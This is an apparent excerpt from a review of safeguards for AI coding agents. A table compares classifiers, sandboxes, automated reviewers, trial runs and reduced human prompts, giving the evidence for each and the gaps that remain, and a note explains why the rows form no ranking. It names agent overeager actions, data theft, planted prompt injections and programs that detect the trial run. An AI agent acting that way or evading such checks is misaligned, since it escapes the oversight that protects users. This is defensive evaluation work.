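| Classifier (auto mode) | Overeager actions, data thefts and planted commands; synthetic attacks; ambiguous requests; harm hidden in tools | Anthropic; Apollo Research; Ji and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Wu, Chen and colleagues | A large published test in which attackers revise their attacks against the current classifier |
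| Sandbox | Weaknesses that researchers looked for and reported; effect on the number of prompts | Outside researchers; Anthropic | Attack success rates with the settings that developers actually use |
| Sandbox with automated reviewer (Auto-review) | Synthetic overeager actions and injections; planted instructions; ambiguous requests | OpenAI; Trajectory Labs; Yang and colleagues | How much the sandbox and the reviewer each contribute |
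| Trial run with automated reviewer (Caper) | Harm hidden in tools; other dangerous coding tasks | Wu, Chen and colleagues | People as reviewers; programs that detect the trial run |
| Fewer prompts for people | A simulated tiring reviewer; 44 people in short sessions | Turan; Yan | Long sessions of real coding work |

The rows don't form a ranking, because none of these studies tested people, a classifier and a sandbox on the same disguised commands. The paired tasks by Wu, Chen and colleagues would suit such a comparison well. The dangerous and harmless versions look identical in the prompt, so a reviewer who approves or refuses everything gets exactly half right.
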